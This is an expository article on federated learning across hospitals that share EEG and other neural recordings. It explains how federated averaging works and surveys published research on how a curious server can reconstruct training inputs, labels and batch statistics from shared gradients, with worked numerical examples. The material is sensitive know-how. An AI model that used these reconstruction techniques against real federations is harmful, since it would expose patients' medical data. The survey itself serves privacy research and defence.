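# Federated learning on neural recordings from several hospitals: what shared updates still reveal, and what secure aggregation and trusted hardware change

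## How hospitals train a shared model without pooling recordings

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several parties without pooling the data. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new copy and sends it out. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method and its name. The work was done at Google with mobile phones in mind, but hospitals and laboratories have since adopted the method for medical data, including recordings of brain activity, because privacy law often keeps them from sharing such data with one another. Each participating hospital or laboratory is called a site, or a client in many papers.

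### Neural recordings, and why one site rarely has enough

The most common kind of neural recording is scalp electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the head to measure the small voltages that large groups of nerve cells produce. The electrodes take hundreds of measurements a second, and a recording can last from a few minutes to several days. Intracranial EEG measures the same kind of voltage with electrodes that a surgeon places on or in the brain, so the recordings come from far fewer people, most of whom have severe epilepsy. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen across the whole brain as a slow, indirect measure of nerve activity.

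The privacy risk differs between these kinds of recording. In *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) rate signals from implanted electrodes as more closely tied to a patient's clinical identity than scalp EEG. They also note that most technical work on privacy uses scalp EEG, because it is cheap to record and large public collections exist. The results of that work may not carry over unchanged to other kinds of recording.

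The shortage of data affects seizure prediction, which aims to recognise from EEG the state that precedes an epileptic seizure, early enough to warn the patient. *FedL2T* (2025) attributes the scarcity of suitable data to seizures being infrequent and EEG being recorded mostly in clinics. Some recorded seizures are also unusable. In *FedCareX*, Ali, Hashmi and colleagues (2026) kept 312 of the 886 seizures in a public collection of 11,640 hours of wearable EEG. The rest came too soon after another seizure or lacked a clean stretch of signal beforehand.

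Federated learning is attractive because it seems to give hospitals most of the benefit of pooling their recordings without having to pool them. In *Federated GNNs for EEG-Based Stroke Assessment*, Protani, Giusti and colleagues (2024) predicted stroke severity on a 42-point clinical scale from the EEG of 72 patients at four hospitals. Models trained on one hospital's patients alone were off by 3.68 points on average. Federated training reduced the error to 3.23 points, and training on the pooled recordings gave 3.22. The test set held only 11 recordings, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

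### A federated round

A model of this kind is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts gradually. Each round $t$ starts with parameters $w_t$ and proceeds as follows.

1. The server chooses the sites that will take part and sends them $w_t$.
2. Each site trains the model on its own recordings, which it has cut into windows: short segments, often a few seconds long, that each serve as one training example.
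3. Each site sends the server an update, the result of that training.
4. The server averages the updates and so obtains $w_{t+1}$, the starting point of the next round.

The average is a weighted one. If site $k$ has $n_k$ examples, all $K$ sites together have $n$, and $w^k_{t+1}$ stands for the parameters that site $k$ sends back, then

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}.$$

A site with three quarters of the examples therefore has three quarters of the influence on the result.

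What exactly does a site send? In the simplest version it computes one gradient: the list of numbers that gives, for every parameter, the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error on the site's data. Call it $g_k$. The server takes one step with the weighted average of the gradients,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If every site uses all its data, this average equals the gradient on the pooled data, so the step is exactly the one that a central computer holding every recording would have taken. McMahan and colleagues call this version FedSGD. Its drawback is the very large number of rounds it needs.

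In federated averaging (FedAvg), each site takes many training steps before it sends an update. Site $k$ splits its $n_k$ recording windows into batches of size $B$, passes over all of them $E$ times, and adjusts its copy of the model after every batch, so it takes $E n_k / B$ steps per round. With 10,000 windows, batches of 100 and five passes, that is 500 steps. The site then sends its new parameters, or equivalently the difference between them and the ones it received.

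Sending parameters instead of a gradient makes little difference if the site has taken only one step, because the server can subtract the new parameters from the old and divide by $\eta$ to get the gradient. After 500 steps, the same calculation gives a sum of 500 gradients, each computed on a different batch and a slightly different model, and the server can't simply separate them. Even a single pass over 10,000 windows in batches of 100 takes 100 steps. Experiments are needed to determine how much combining gradients in this way protects patients.

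### Hospitals are not phones

McMahan and colleagues designed the method for many phones, each belonging to one person and available only some of the time. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, calls this setting cross-device and distinguishes it from the cross-silo setting, in which the members are organisations. A cross-device federation can have up to ten billion members, and a given phone will probably contribute to a training task once. A cross-silo federation typically has between 2 and 100 members. The server can identify each one, and each can take part in every round.

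Working medical federations are at the low end of that range. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* describes one with three sites that trained on MRI scans of the brain, which are images of anatomy rather than recordings of activity. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* describes one that linked eight German university hospitals and trained on CT scans of the heart for 20 rounds, with ten local passes per round.

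The privacy problem changes when only a few hospitals take part and they do so regularly. If a hospital sends updates in 20 successive rounds, the server holds 20 updates derived from the same patients. A hospital also cannot stay anonymous among so few participants. McMahan and colleagues suggested that phones could send their updates through an anonymising network, since the averaging does not depend on knowing who sent each one. The German cardiac federation did roughly the reverse to keep strangers out. Its server accepted connections only from listed addresses, with a username and password, which also tied each update to its hospital.

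Hospitals also differ from phones because each hospital's update combines data from many patients. With phones, each client corresponds to one person, so a method that hides one client's contribution hides that person's. Some EEG studies use the same arrangement as phones. In *SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026), each client is one person and the server is a trusted institution, such as a hospital. Results from these studies don't transfer directly to a federation in which the hospitals are the clients.

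Hospitals also differ in whom they treat and how they record. Ali and colleagues used a collection of wearable-EEG recordings from five European centres, only one of which enrols children. Clinicians chose each patient's electrode layout based on where they suspected the seizures began, and some seizure labels came from software instead of a clinician. A federation has to train one model despite these differences, without anyone being able to look at all the data.

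### One federation in detail

In *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets*, Baykara, Pandey and colleagues (2025) built a seizure predictor for four simulated hospitals. Each hospital was a public dataset that the researchers had downloaded: CHB-MIT (22 children and young adults whose doctors had withdrawn their anti-seizure medication), Helsinki (79 newborns in intensive care), Siena (14 adults) and NCH (14 patients, mostly children, from a sleep laboratory). The recordings and the differences between them are real.

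The researchers took a single EEG channel from each recording, discarded the seizures and the ten minutes after each one, and cut the rest into two-second windows of 256 numbers. The model had to classify each window as "preictal" (from the hour before a seizure) or "interictal" (from the normal activity between seizures). It was a small neural network with 330,242 parameters, and each site made one pass over its data per round.

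The averaging formula caused trouble here because $n_k$ counts windows rather than patients. CHB-MIT supplied 2.76 million of the 3.6 million windows, or about 77%, and Helsinki supplied under 6%, although Helsinki has more than three times as many patients and more than twice as many seizures. This is partly because the windows overlap, by as much as 95% in CHB-MIT. At that overlap, each moment of a recording appears in about twenty training examples. The table gives the shared model's accuracy, in percent, on each site's test data; guessing would score about 50.

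| How the model was trained | CHB-MIT | Siena | NCH | Helsinki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, sites weighted by number of windows | 89.0 | 58.9 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Federated, sites weighted equally | 82.6 | 68.5 | 55.4 | 53.8 |
| Federated, equal weights, 10,000 random windows per site in each round | 81.5 | 76.6 | 68.7 | 81.7 |
| All recordings pooled | 82.7 | 75.8 | 66.4 | 91.9 |

With the standard weights, the shared model was useless for newborns and for the sleep-laboratory patients. Having every site train on the same number of randomly drawn windows fixed most of this problem. A model trained only on Helsinki's data did even better on Helsinki's own test data, at 96.4%, but scored only 52.4% on CHB-MIT and 46.3% on NCH. A hospital that joins therefore mainly gains a model that also works on other hospitals' patients.

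(Baykara and colleagues describe their test split only as 80-10-10. If they split by window and not by patient, near-copies of training windows will have ended up in the test data, so it is safer to compare the scores with one another than to take them at face value.)

The researchers protect each site's summary statistics more carefully than its trained parameters. Before training, the sites need a common mean and standard deviation for the signal. Each site adds a random mask to its totals, and the masks cancel when the server adds the totals together, so the server never receives any one site's unmasked figures. The researchers also decided against setting the number of random windows to the size of the smallest dataset, because that would have disclosed the dataset's size. But in every training round, each site sends the server all 330,242 trained parameters unmasked.

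Other federated studies of EEG are also simulations, to varying degrees. *Federated Few-Shot Learning for Epileptic Seizure Detection Under Privacy Constraints* (Sysoykova, Haslgrübler and colleagues, 2025) divided one hospital's public collection into four simulated hospitals of about 50 patients each. Ali and colleagues kept the data divided among its five real centres, but worked from a public release. Protani and colleagues had data from four real hospitals, but ran all their experiments on one machine. These experiments are enough to show whether the training works, but they are weaker evidence about privacy in practice because no recording had to be kept from anyone.

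### Who could learn something, and from what

Four kinds of observer come into question.

The server sees more than any other party because it has the model it sent out and receives every site's update in every round, unless the sites use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. Avent and colleagues distinguish two ways a server might misuse this position. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but studies what it receives. A malicious server departs from the protocol, for example by altering the model it sends out so that the sites' updates reveal more.

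Each hospital sees the shared model at the start of each round and knows its own contribution. In a large federation, it can infer little from this about any other hospital's contribution. In a federation of two, a hospital that knows the averaging weights can subtract its own share to recover the other hospital's parameters. In a federation of three, the subtraction gives an average of the other two hospitals' parameters.

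Ordinary encryption hides most of what an eavesdropper could learn from network traffic. Protani and colleagues and the German cardiac federation both encrypted their connections with TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. TLS protects a message only until it reaches the recipient. In Protani and colleagues' system, messages pass through a relay that keeps the sites' models until training ends, so whoever runs the relay has much the same access as the server.

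People who receive the final model see only its parameters, not the individual updates. If the model is offered through a service, they see only its answers to queries. But they are the largest group of observers and the hardest to control, because they can include other hospitals, companies and the public, long after training ends.

Any of these parties might attempt four kinds of attack. Reconstruction recovers a training input, such as a window of somebody's EEG, wholly or approximately from an update. Membership inference determines whether a given person's data was used in training. Attribute inference deduces a property of a person or dataset that the training task did not need to expose. Identity linkage matches data or features to a known person, using a reference recording of that person that the attacker already holds.

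Neural recordings contain a lot of information that the last two could exploit. *Privacy-Preserving Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Xia, Duch and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which researchers inferred alcohol use disorder and age group from EEG, and smoking status from functional MRI. In another experiment in the review, researchers identified people from their EEG with more than 90% accuracy on each of four datasets. Membership in the training data can be sensitive even without such inferences, because someone whose recordings helped train a seizure predictor very likely has epilepsy. All these experiments started from the recordings, so they show what an attacker could do with a recording but not how much of that information survives in an update.

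### The argument that the data stay local

Papers on federated EEG often treat the privacy question as settled by the design. Baykara and colleagues write that "no raw EEG or private patient data ever leave a hospital." Sysoykova and colleagues infer strict privacy compliance from the fact that the sites exchange only parameters, and Jia and colleagues reason in much the same way. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

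1. The recordings stay at the site.
2. Only parameters leave the site.
3. Parameters are not recordings.
4. Therefore nothing about the patients leaves the site.

The first premise is true of a properly run federation, and it removes one risk, the theft of a central archive of recordings.

Hospitals send mostly model updates, but they often send a few other things too, such as the number of examples they hold. In the system of Ali and colleagues, each site also sends a score for how reliable its seizure labels are. These extra disclosures are small, and a system could avoid them.

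The third premise is also true, in the sense that nobody could see a brain wave by looking at a list of parameters. But this isn't because an update is too small to hold recordings. One update in the study by Baykara and colleagues contains as many numbers as about 1,290 of their recording windows, so it would have room for that many, though it doesn't necessarily contain them.

A model update can carry information about a hospital's recordings without containing them, just as a reader can learn from a neurologist's written report whether the patient has epilepsy without seeing the EEG. An update carries no information about the recordings only if it would have been the same whatever they contained. In any federation that works, updates depend on the recordings, because otherwise the model could not learn from them.

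A hospital's update depends on its recordings. The update may sometimes reflect, roughly, only patterns common to many patients, but nothing in the federated round prevents it from also reflecting something peculiar to one. Avent and colleagues say that the basic method comes with no formal guarantee of privacy. Sun and colleagues reach the same judgement for brain data, concluding that keeping the recordings in place reduces their direct exposure but does not by itself put a strict limit on reconstruction or on either kind of inference.

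McMahan and colleagues noted in the original paper that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and will usually contain much less. That limit still allows an update to reveal a lot, and they gave an example close to it in a footnote. Suppose a phone trains a simple text model in which each word has its own parameters, and sends the gradient over everything its owner has typed. The parameters of a word that never occurred receive a gradient of zero, so the server can tell from the nonzero entries exactly which words the owner used, even though the text never left the phone. The dense networks that process EEG have no such one-to-one correspondence between parameters and content. In the same footnote, McMahan and colleagues remarked that a sum of many gradients from a dense network is harder to attack, though attacks remain possible.

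## Why a gradient carries information about the data behind it

A dense network's gradient can expose much more than a list of words, even though the network, unlike McMahan and colleagues' text model, has no parameters reserved for single words. In the simplest case, the server can recover the whole training example with one division.

### One neuron, one example

A linear neuron multiplies each value of its input by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds one more parameter, the bias. With input $x$, weights $w$ and bias $b$, its output is

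$$z = w \cdot x + b.$$

The rest of the model turns $z$ into a prediction, and a loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the prediction is. The error signal, $\delta = \partial \ell / \partial z$, is the rate at which the loss changes when $z$ changes. Raising the bias slightly raises $z$ by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is just $\delta$. Raising a weight slightly raises $z$ by that amount times the matching input value, so the gradient for the weight is $\delta$ times that value:

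$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \delta\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \delta.$$

Suppose the input is $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and the error signal is 0.3. The site then sends $0.3 \times (2, -1, 0.5) = (0.6, -0.3, 0.15)$ as the weight gradient and 0.3 as the bias gradient. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the input exactly, and doing so doesn't require the weights or the loss.

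Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, pointed out that an earlier system for collaborative training could leak local data to an honest-but-curious server, and proposed encrypting the gradients. Zhu and Blaschko (2020), in *R-GAP*, credit them with discovering that the bias gradient makes it possible to recover the data.

The result holds beyond a single neuron. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved that a server can compute the input to any fully connected layer (one in which every neuron receives every input value), regardless of the other layers. If that layer comes first, its input is the training example. Many classifiers have such a layer only at the end, where the server can use the same calculation to get the features that earlier layers computed from the example. Those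 features usually still contain some information about the example.

The only condition is that at least one neuron in the layer has a non-zero error signal. If the model already fits an example perfectly, all its error signals are zero and the division becomes zero by zero. All such examples produce the same gradient. Geiping and colleagues add that in practice gradients shrink during training but rarely vanish.

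### A second example spoils the division

Sites rarely compute a gradient on one example. Add a second one, $(1, 1, 0)$, with an error signal of $-0.1$:

| | Error signal | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example, $(2, -1, 0.5)$ | 0.3 | $(0.6, -0.3, 0.15)$ | 0.3 | $(2, -1, 0.5)$ |
| Second example, $(1, 1, 0)$ | $-0.1$ | $(-0.1, -0.1, 0)$ | $-0.1$ | $(1, 1, 0)$ |
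| Both together | | $(0.5, -0.4, 0.15)$ | 0.2 | $(2.5, -2, 0.75)$ |

The site sends only the last row, whose ratio matches neither input. That ratio is 1.5 times the first input minus 0.5 times the second. If the site averages instead of adding, both gradients halve and the ratio stays the same. *No More Guessing* (2026) describes the general case, in which the server obtains a linear combination of the inputs in the batch and the hard part is separating them.

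### Depending on the data, determining it, and computing it

An update can depend on the data without determining it, as the two-example case shows. Even when an update does determine the data, it doesn't follow that somebody can compute the data from it.

The summed gradient depends on both examples, since adding the second one changed it, but it doesn't determine them. The server has only four equations for the six unknown values in the two inputs. It also has the model, so it can rule out pairs whose error signals would not fit, but this doesn't make up for the missing equations. The dependence alone can be enough for membership or attribute inference, since neither requires the attacker to recover a signal.

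A real layer has hundreds or thousands of neurons, each with its own error signals, so each gives a different mixture of the same inputs. A second neuron with error signals of 0.1 and 0.1 would give the ratio $(1.5, 0, 0.25)$, the midpoint between the two examples. Given enough neurons, can the gradient determine the whole batch?

*SPEAR* (Dimitrov et al., 2024) shows that the examples mixed together in a gradient can be separated for fully connected networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative outputs with zero. At the start of training, ReLU makes about half of a layer's error signals zero. This pattern of zeros is enough, with high probability, to distinguish the correct separation from false ones, provided the batch has fewer examples than the layer has neurons and fewer than it has input values. Dimitrov and colleagues recovered batches of up to about 25 images exactly, in around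 a minute per batch.

The running time of their method grows exponentially with the batch size. For larger batches, the gradient still determined the images, but the method took far too long to find them. *SPEAR++* (2025) replaced the slow step with a more efficient search and recovered all 100 of its test batches, each containing 150 small images, from a network with layers of 4,000 neurons. The improvement came from the algorithm, since the gradients held no more information than before. A hospital that relies on the computation taking too long should therefore consider what someone could later do with updates that the server has kept.

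### Searching for an input that fits

Most networks don't begin with a fully connected layer, so the server cannot simply divide. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, proposed a more general approach at a time when, they write, people had long believed gradients safe to share. An honest-but-curious server has the model, so it can calculate what gradient any invented example would have produced. Reconstruction then becomes a search for the invented example whose gradient comes closest to the one that the site sent:

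$$(\hat{x}, \hat{y}) = \arg\min_{x',\, y'} \left\| \nabla_w\, \ell\big(F(x'; w),\, y'\big) - g \right\|^2.$$

Here $F$ is the model, $w$ now stands for all its parameters, $g$ is the observed gradient, and $x'$ and $y'$ are the candidate input and label. In the one-neuron example, the observed gradient is $(0.6, -0.3, 0.15)$ for the weights and 0.3 for the bias. A candidate input of $(1, 1, 0)$ with the same error signal of 0.3 would produce a gradient of $(0.3, 0.3, 0)$ for the weights and 0.3 for the bias, at a squared distance of about 0.47 from the observed gradient. The true input has a distance of zero.

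Zhu and Blaschko note that Wang and colleagues had earlier matched gradients as one component of a larger system. Zhu, Liu and Han showed that matching gradients was enough by itself to recover small images almost pixel for pixel, though from untrained networks that they had altered to make the objective smoother.

A distance of zero doesn't prove that the server has found the right example. Suppose the neuron in the one-neuron case has no bias and estimates the probability that an example belongs to some class. With the usual loss, the error signal is that probability minus the label (1 if the example belongs, 0 if not). An error signal of 0.3 then means that the neuron gave a probability of 30% to a class the example didn't belong to. An input 2.14 times as large would have lowered the probability to 14%. The weight gradient is the error signal times the input, and $2.14 \times 0.14$ is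 about 0.3, so the two inputs have the same weight gradient. With a bias, the server could distinguish them, because the bias gradient would be 0.3 for one and 0.14 for the other.

Zhu and Blaschko use the term "twin data" for different inputs that produce the same gradient, and they derive such inputs for deep networks too. They suggest that twin data are one reason why the search for an input that matches a gradient is so sensitive to its starting point, since the search may reach the twin instead of the original input.

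### Why labels are easier

The label is usually much easier to recover than the input. In a classifier with several classes, the error signal at each output is the probability the model gave that class, minus 1 if the class is the true one. If the model assigns three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second is correct, the error signals are 0.5, $-0.7$ and 0.2. Only the true class can have a negative error signal, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

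The gradients of the last layer preserve this difference in sign, so the server can read the label from them without any search. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) recovered every label this way in tests on three image collections, while searching for the input and label together recovered between 79% and 90% of them. The rule needs a separate gradient for each example. Adding up the error signals in a batch loses only some of the information. If a class is absent from the batch, every term at its output is positive, so a negative total there means that at least one example belonged to that class. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of these attacks, reports that later methods can also count the examples in each class.

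A label also has only a few possible values, two in Baykara and colleagues' seizure predictor, while an input can contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many later attacks therefore determine the labels first, which simplifies the search for the inputs. In a medical federation, the label may itself be sensitive because it can be a diagnosis.

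### What the server already knows about the data

Where several inputs fit a gradient equally well, outside knowledge can help choose between them. If the server knew that no input value could exceed 3, it could rule out the twin in the example above, whose first value is 4.28. The usual way to build in such knowledge is to add a penalty to the objective, so that the search minimises

$$\left\| \nabla_w\, \ell\big(F(x'; w),\, y'\big) - g \right\|^2 + \lambda R(x'),$$

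where $R$ is large for implausible inputs and $\lambda$ sets how much plausibility counts. Geiping and colleagues used a penalty called total variation, which favours images whose neighbouring pixels are similar. (They also compared only the directions of the gradients, ignoring their lengths.) In their own comparison the penalty helped only slightly. It also encodes an assumption about photographs, and there is no guarantee that it suits other data.

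A stronger form of prior knowledge is a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic examples of some kind of data. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) at first confined the search to images that such a model can produce. A small colour image has 3,072 values, but one of the generators the paper mentions makes such images from 100 numbers, so the search space is far smaller. The paper also found that a server without a suitable generator could train one from the gradients it had observed over many rounds. This matters for hospitals, which may send updates from the same patients round after round.

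Prior knowledge can thus produce a close approximation of the data even when the gradient alone does not determine it, but it can also produce a reconstruction that looks realistic and is wrong. Geiping and colleagues found that reconstructions from trained networks drifted towards features typical of the class, such as feathers that were bluer than in the original photograph. Du and colleagues reconstructed pictures of clocks that had the right outline but showed the wrong time. A realistic-looking signal would therefore be weak evidence that an attacker had recovered a particular patient's signal.

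### What blurs the link

Several ordinary features of networks and training make reconstruction harder, but none of them proves that the information is gone. Geiping and colleagues warn that the failure of an attack with its default settings does not guarantee security.

A convolutional layer slides a small filter along the input and applies the same few weights at every position. The gradient for each weight adds up contributions from all positions, so it mixes fragments of one example much as a batch gradient mixes separate examples. Zhu and Blaschko point out that this gives far fewer equations about the input than a fully connected layer would. But each output of the convolution gives another equation if the server can work out that output from the later layers. In their tests, how the layers fitted together mattered more than the number of parameters, and some convolutional networks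 allowed full recovery of the input while others with many more parameters did not.

Max pooling keeps the largest of a few neighbouring values and drops the rest. The dropped values don't affect the prediction at that point, so their error signals there are zero. Du and colleagues tested how much this protects images in a small image network, using a measure of visible difference between the original and reconstructed images. They treat anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. The network scored 0.0044 with its pooling layers and zero without them, so pooling hardly protected the images. Removing the biases raised the score to 0.033, and shrinking the filters from three pixels across to one raised it to 0.15.

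They also found that removing ReLU helped the attacker, because ReLU erases information. But ReLU can make a different attack possible. Dimitrov and colleagues used the zeros it produces to separate a batch.

Each example added to a batch brings more unknowns, while the gradient stays the same length. Du and colleagues prove that if a batch has more values in total than the model has parameters, at least one different batch has exactly the same gradient. For Baykara and colleagues' model, that point comes at 1,291 windows. The theorem does not guarantee that every window is protected, because the alternative batch might differ from the real one in only a few windows. Smaller batches cannot necessarily be recovered from their gradients.

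The order of the examples in a batch does not affect the gradient. A search for the ten examples behind a batch's gradient therefore has about 3.6 million equally good answers, one for each ordering. Zhu, Liu and Han suspect that this is why their search slowed down on batches. It does not protect patients, because their recording windows would be just as exposed in any order.

Guo and colleagues give an upper bound on the attacker's reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size. Their proof assumes that the objective has a single lowest point, which is false when twin data exist. A hospital would also want a lower bound on the error rather than an upper one.

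Averaging doesn't protect everyone equally. When Geiping and colleagues reconstructed a batch of 100 images from its averaged gradient, most were unrecognisable, but a few were clear enough to identify the object. An average error over a batch can hide the few people whose data the attack recovers well.

**Several local steps.** Summing gradients in federated averaging sometimes hides nothing. If a site trains the single neuron twice on the first example, the error signal might be 0.3 the first time and, because the model has improved, 0.25 the second. The gradients then add up to $(1.1, -0.55, 0.275)$ for the weights and 0.55 for the bias, and dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient again gives exactly the input. Geiping and colleagues found similarly that taking 100 local steps on one image in a deep network did not make the reconstruction worse. Reconstruction failed only with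 a step size so large that training itself would have broken down.

When Du and colleagues used more images, training repeatedly on the same batch of four or eight, the reconstructions were unrecognisable by the fourth step. They also derive an error that builds up with each extra step when the server treats the whole update as a single gradient. When they split the data into smaller batches instead, reconstruction failed as the number of batches grew, even for an attacker who knew the site's training settings. The longest of these tests had ten steps, far fewer than a hospital with thousands of windows would usually take.

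## How well reconstruction works under realistic training, and on signals

An honest-but-curious server only receives the updates that normal training produces, so it can't make a hospital use smaller batches or run one training step instead of hundreds. Researchers have disagreed since about 2021 over whether such a server could reconstruct anything useful from an ordinary federation. Nearly all their evidence comes from photographs and medical images, though a few experiments have used signals such as electricity consumption and battery measurements.

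### What the early attacks took for granted

In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that the code for Geiping and colleagues' attack gave the attacker two kinds of information that sites don't need to share.

One was the batch-normalisation statistics. Many networks use batch normalisation to rescale the values passing through a layer to a standard mean and variance. During training, the layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch. It also keeps running averages of both, which the finished model uses for its predictions. Geiping and colleagues' code gave the attacker the exact mean and variance of the private batch, as well as the label of every example.

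Huang and colleagues then removed these advantages. They attacked a batch of 16 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel-wide images. An attacker who had to estimate the batch statistics still recovered rough versions of the photographs, but lost detail. The same attacker's reconstruction of a single high-resolution photograph was unrecognisable. Withholding the labels also made reconstructions worse. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so several images in a batch often share a label, and the label-recovery methods they considered couldn't determine how many images had each label.

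With both advantages restored, the attack worked well on small batches. Huang and colleagues scored the reconstructions with LPIPS, a measure of visible difference on which identical images score zero. The average score was 0.19 for single images and 0.45 for batches of 16 and of 32. But the best reconstruction from batches of 32 scored 0.18, so the most exposed image was recovered about as clearly as a typical image attacked alone. They concluded that batches smaller than 32 were unsafe and that sites should not share their batch statistics.

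Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, studied sites that do send their running averages to the server. Earlier attacks treated these averages as fixed and failed when training changed them. The change itself is informative, though. In this study, each batch changed the running mean by the rule

$$m_{\text{new}} = 0.9\, m_{\text{old}} + 0.1\, m_{\text{batch}}.$$

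If the running mean moves from 2.0 to 2.3, the batch's mean must have been 5. The server holds both running means, so it can calculate the batch's mean exactly after one step, but after several steps it can recover only a blend of the batches' means. Hatamizadeh and colleagues built an attack that used these statistics as an extra constraint on the search, and it succeeded where previously published attacks had failed.

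However, it succeeded on only one of their nine simulated clients. The clients trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network pretrained on photographs, to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Each client made one pass over its data per round. Eight had between 8 and 512 images, in batches of four or eight, and the ninth had a single image.

The attack started from an average chest X-ray, computed from a different public collection, which already resembled every patient's image to some degree. On SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images, this starting image scored 0.37 against the ninth client's X-ray before the attack had done anything. The researchers therefore measured leakage as the relative improvement over the starting image:

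$$\frac{\text{SSIM}(\text{original},\, \text{reconstruction}) - \text{SSIM}(\text{original},\, \text{start})}{\text{SSIM}(\text{original},\, \text{start})}.$$

Only the client with one image had a positive score. Another client had eight images and sent its update after a single step, but its reconstructions were still no closer to the originals than the average X-ray was. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs of the retina. In later rounds, the reconstructions from larger clients began to look like real X-rays, but none matched an image in the training set. They concluded that clients with realistic amounts of data were not at high risk.

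### Two opposite verdicts

Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) reached a similar view in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* after running nine attacks in a simulated federation. Most of their tests used a small convolutional network and either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. With 100 clients, each had about 500 images. At a batch size of ten, one pass over them takes 40 to 50 steps, depending on whether you count the fifth of the images that each client set aside for testing.

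Under these conditions, Geiping and colleagues' attack produced a few vaguely recognisable images. With 10 clients, each holding ten times as many images, it produced blocks of colour. The attack also failed with larger batches of 50 or with five passes over the data. Zhu, Huang and Xie judged the results by eye and gave no score, so the number of images that counted as recognisable is unknown.

One attack in their study searched among the outputs of a pre-trained image generator. Its pictures became clearer when clients had more data or trained for longer, even though both make reconstruction harder. The researchers suspected that the pictures came mostly from the generator. The attack recovered nothing when they replaced the generator with an untrained one, so the clearer pictures were a sign that the update had contributed less to them.

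Zhu and colleagues write that no existing attack can effectively compromise private images unless the attacker breaks the protocol or alters the model, but their own results include an exception. When they switched to a simple network made only of fully connected layers and gave each client about 50 images, one attack recovered the images in high quality, even though each client had gone over its data twice in batches of ten. They discount this case because the simple network reaches only 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 73% for their convolutional network. That is a fair reason to discount it for photographs, but it would not apply to tasks that a simple network handles well.

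Guo and colleagues reach much the same view in their 2025 review. They consider the honest-but-curious attack the most practical kind because it needs no trained generator, outside data or altered model, but they found its results unsatisfactory. They judge that ordinary federated averaging with several local steps already offers resistance.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue instead, in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, that the gradient contained the necessary information and earlier attacks failed because they searched badly. To test the usual explanation, that many different inputs fit a gradient equally well, they ran an earlier attack on single small images. Its search typically ended at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2 from the target. When they added visible noise to the true images, the distance stayed below 0.1. A search that stops at 0.2 has therefore not found a second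 solution, since its result matches the target gradient less closely than a noisy copy of the true image does.

This is good evidence about single images but weaker evidence about large batches, where Du and colleagues proved that different data can produce identical gradients.

FedLeak, the attack by Fan and colleagues, compares only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values, and it dampens search steps that would overshoot. The server knows the model, the learning rate and the batch size, but not the batch statistics or anything about the site's data. To choose realistic settings, Fan and colleagues surveyed published federations and software libraries. They found that batches usually hold 16 to 64 examples and a site most often takes either one step or one full pass over its data before sending an update.

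Their hardest images were microscope pictures of lung and colon tissue, which 100 simulated clients used to train a pre-trained ResNet with ten layers. They report results as PSNR, which compares the typical error with the range of possible pixel values:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\text{range of values}}{\text{root-mean-square error}}.$$

An error of 10% of the range gives 20 decibels, and an error of 32% gives 10. Fan and colleagues treat anything below 10 decibels as meaningless and anything above 20 as a very high risk. With one local step, FedLeak scored 18.40 decibels on batches of 16 tissue images and 16.06 on batches of 64. On photographs of skin lesions, which have a simpler structure, it scored 23.35 and 22.16 at the same batch sizes.

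Reconstructions became less accurate as clients took more local steps. With batches of 16, the score on tissue images fell from 18.40 decibels after one step to 15.57 after four and 13.55 after twelve, a full pass over a client's 200 images. A score of 13.55 corresponds to an error of about 21% of the pixel range. Three volunteers compared the twelve-step reconstructions with the originals and found a strong resemblance in 20.4% of cases, against 0.35% for the best earlier attack.

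(The comparison favours the attacker a little. For each original, the researchers picked out the most similar reconstruction, which a real server could not do.)

Two differences could explain why experiments on similar networks gave such different results. FedLeak is a stronger attack than any in the study by Zhu, Huang and Xie, and the sites trained differently. Fan and colleagues' clients used a learning rate of 0.0001, so their models probably changed very little in twelve steps, and the update stayed close to a single gradient over all the images. Zhu, Huang and Xie mostly used a rate of 0.1 over 40 or more steps, which moves the model much further between one gradient and the next. Neither study varied the learning rate systematically, so it is only a plausible explanation.

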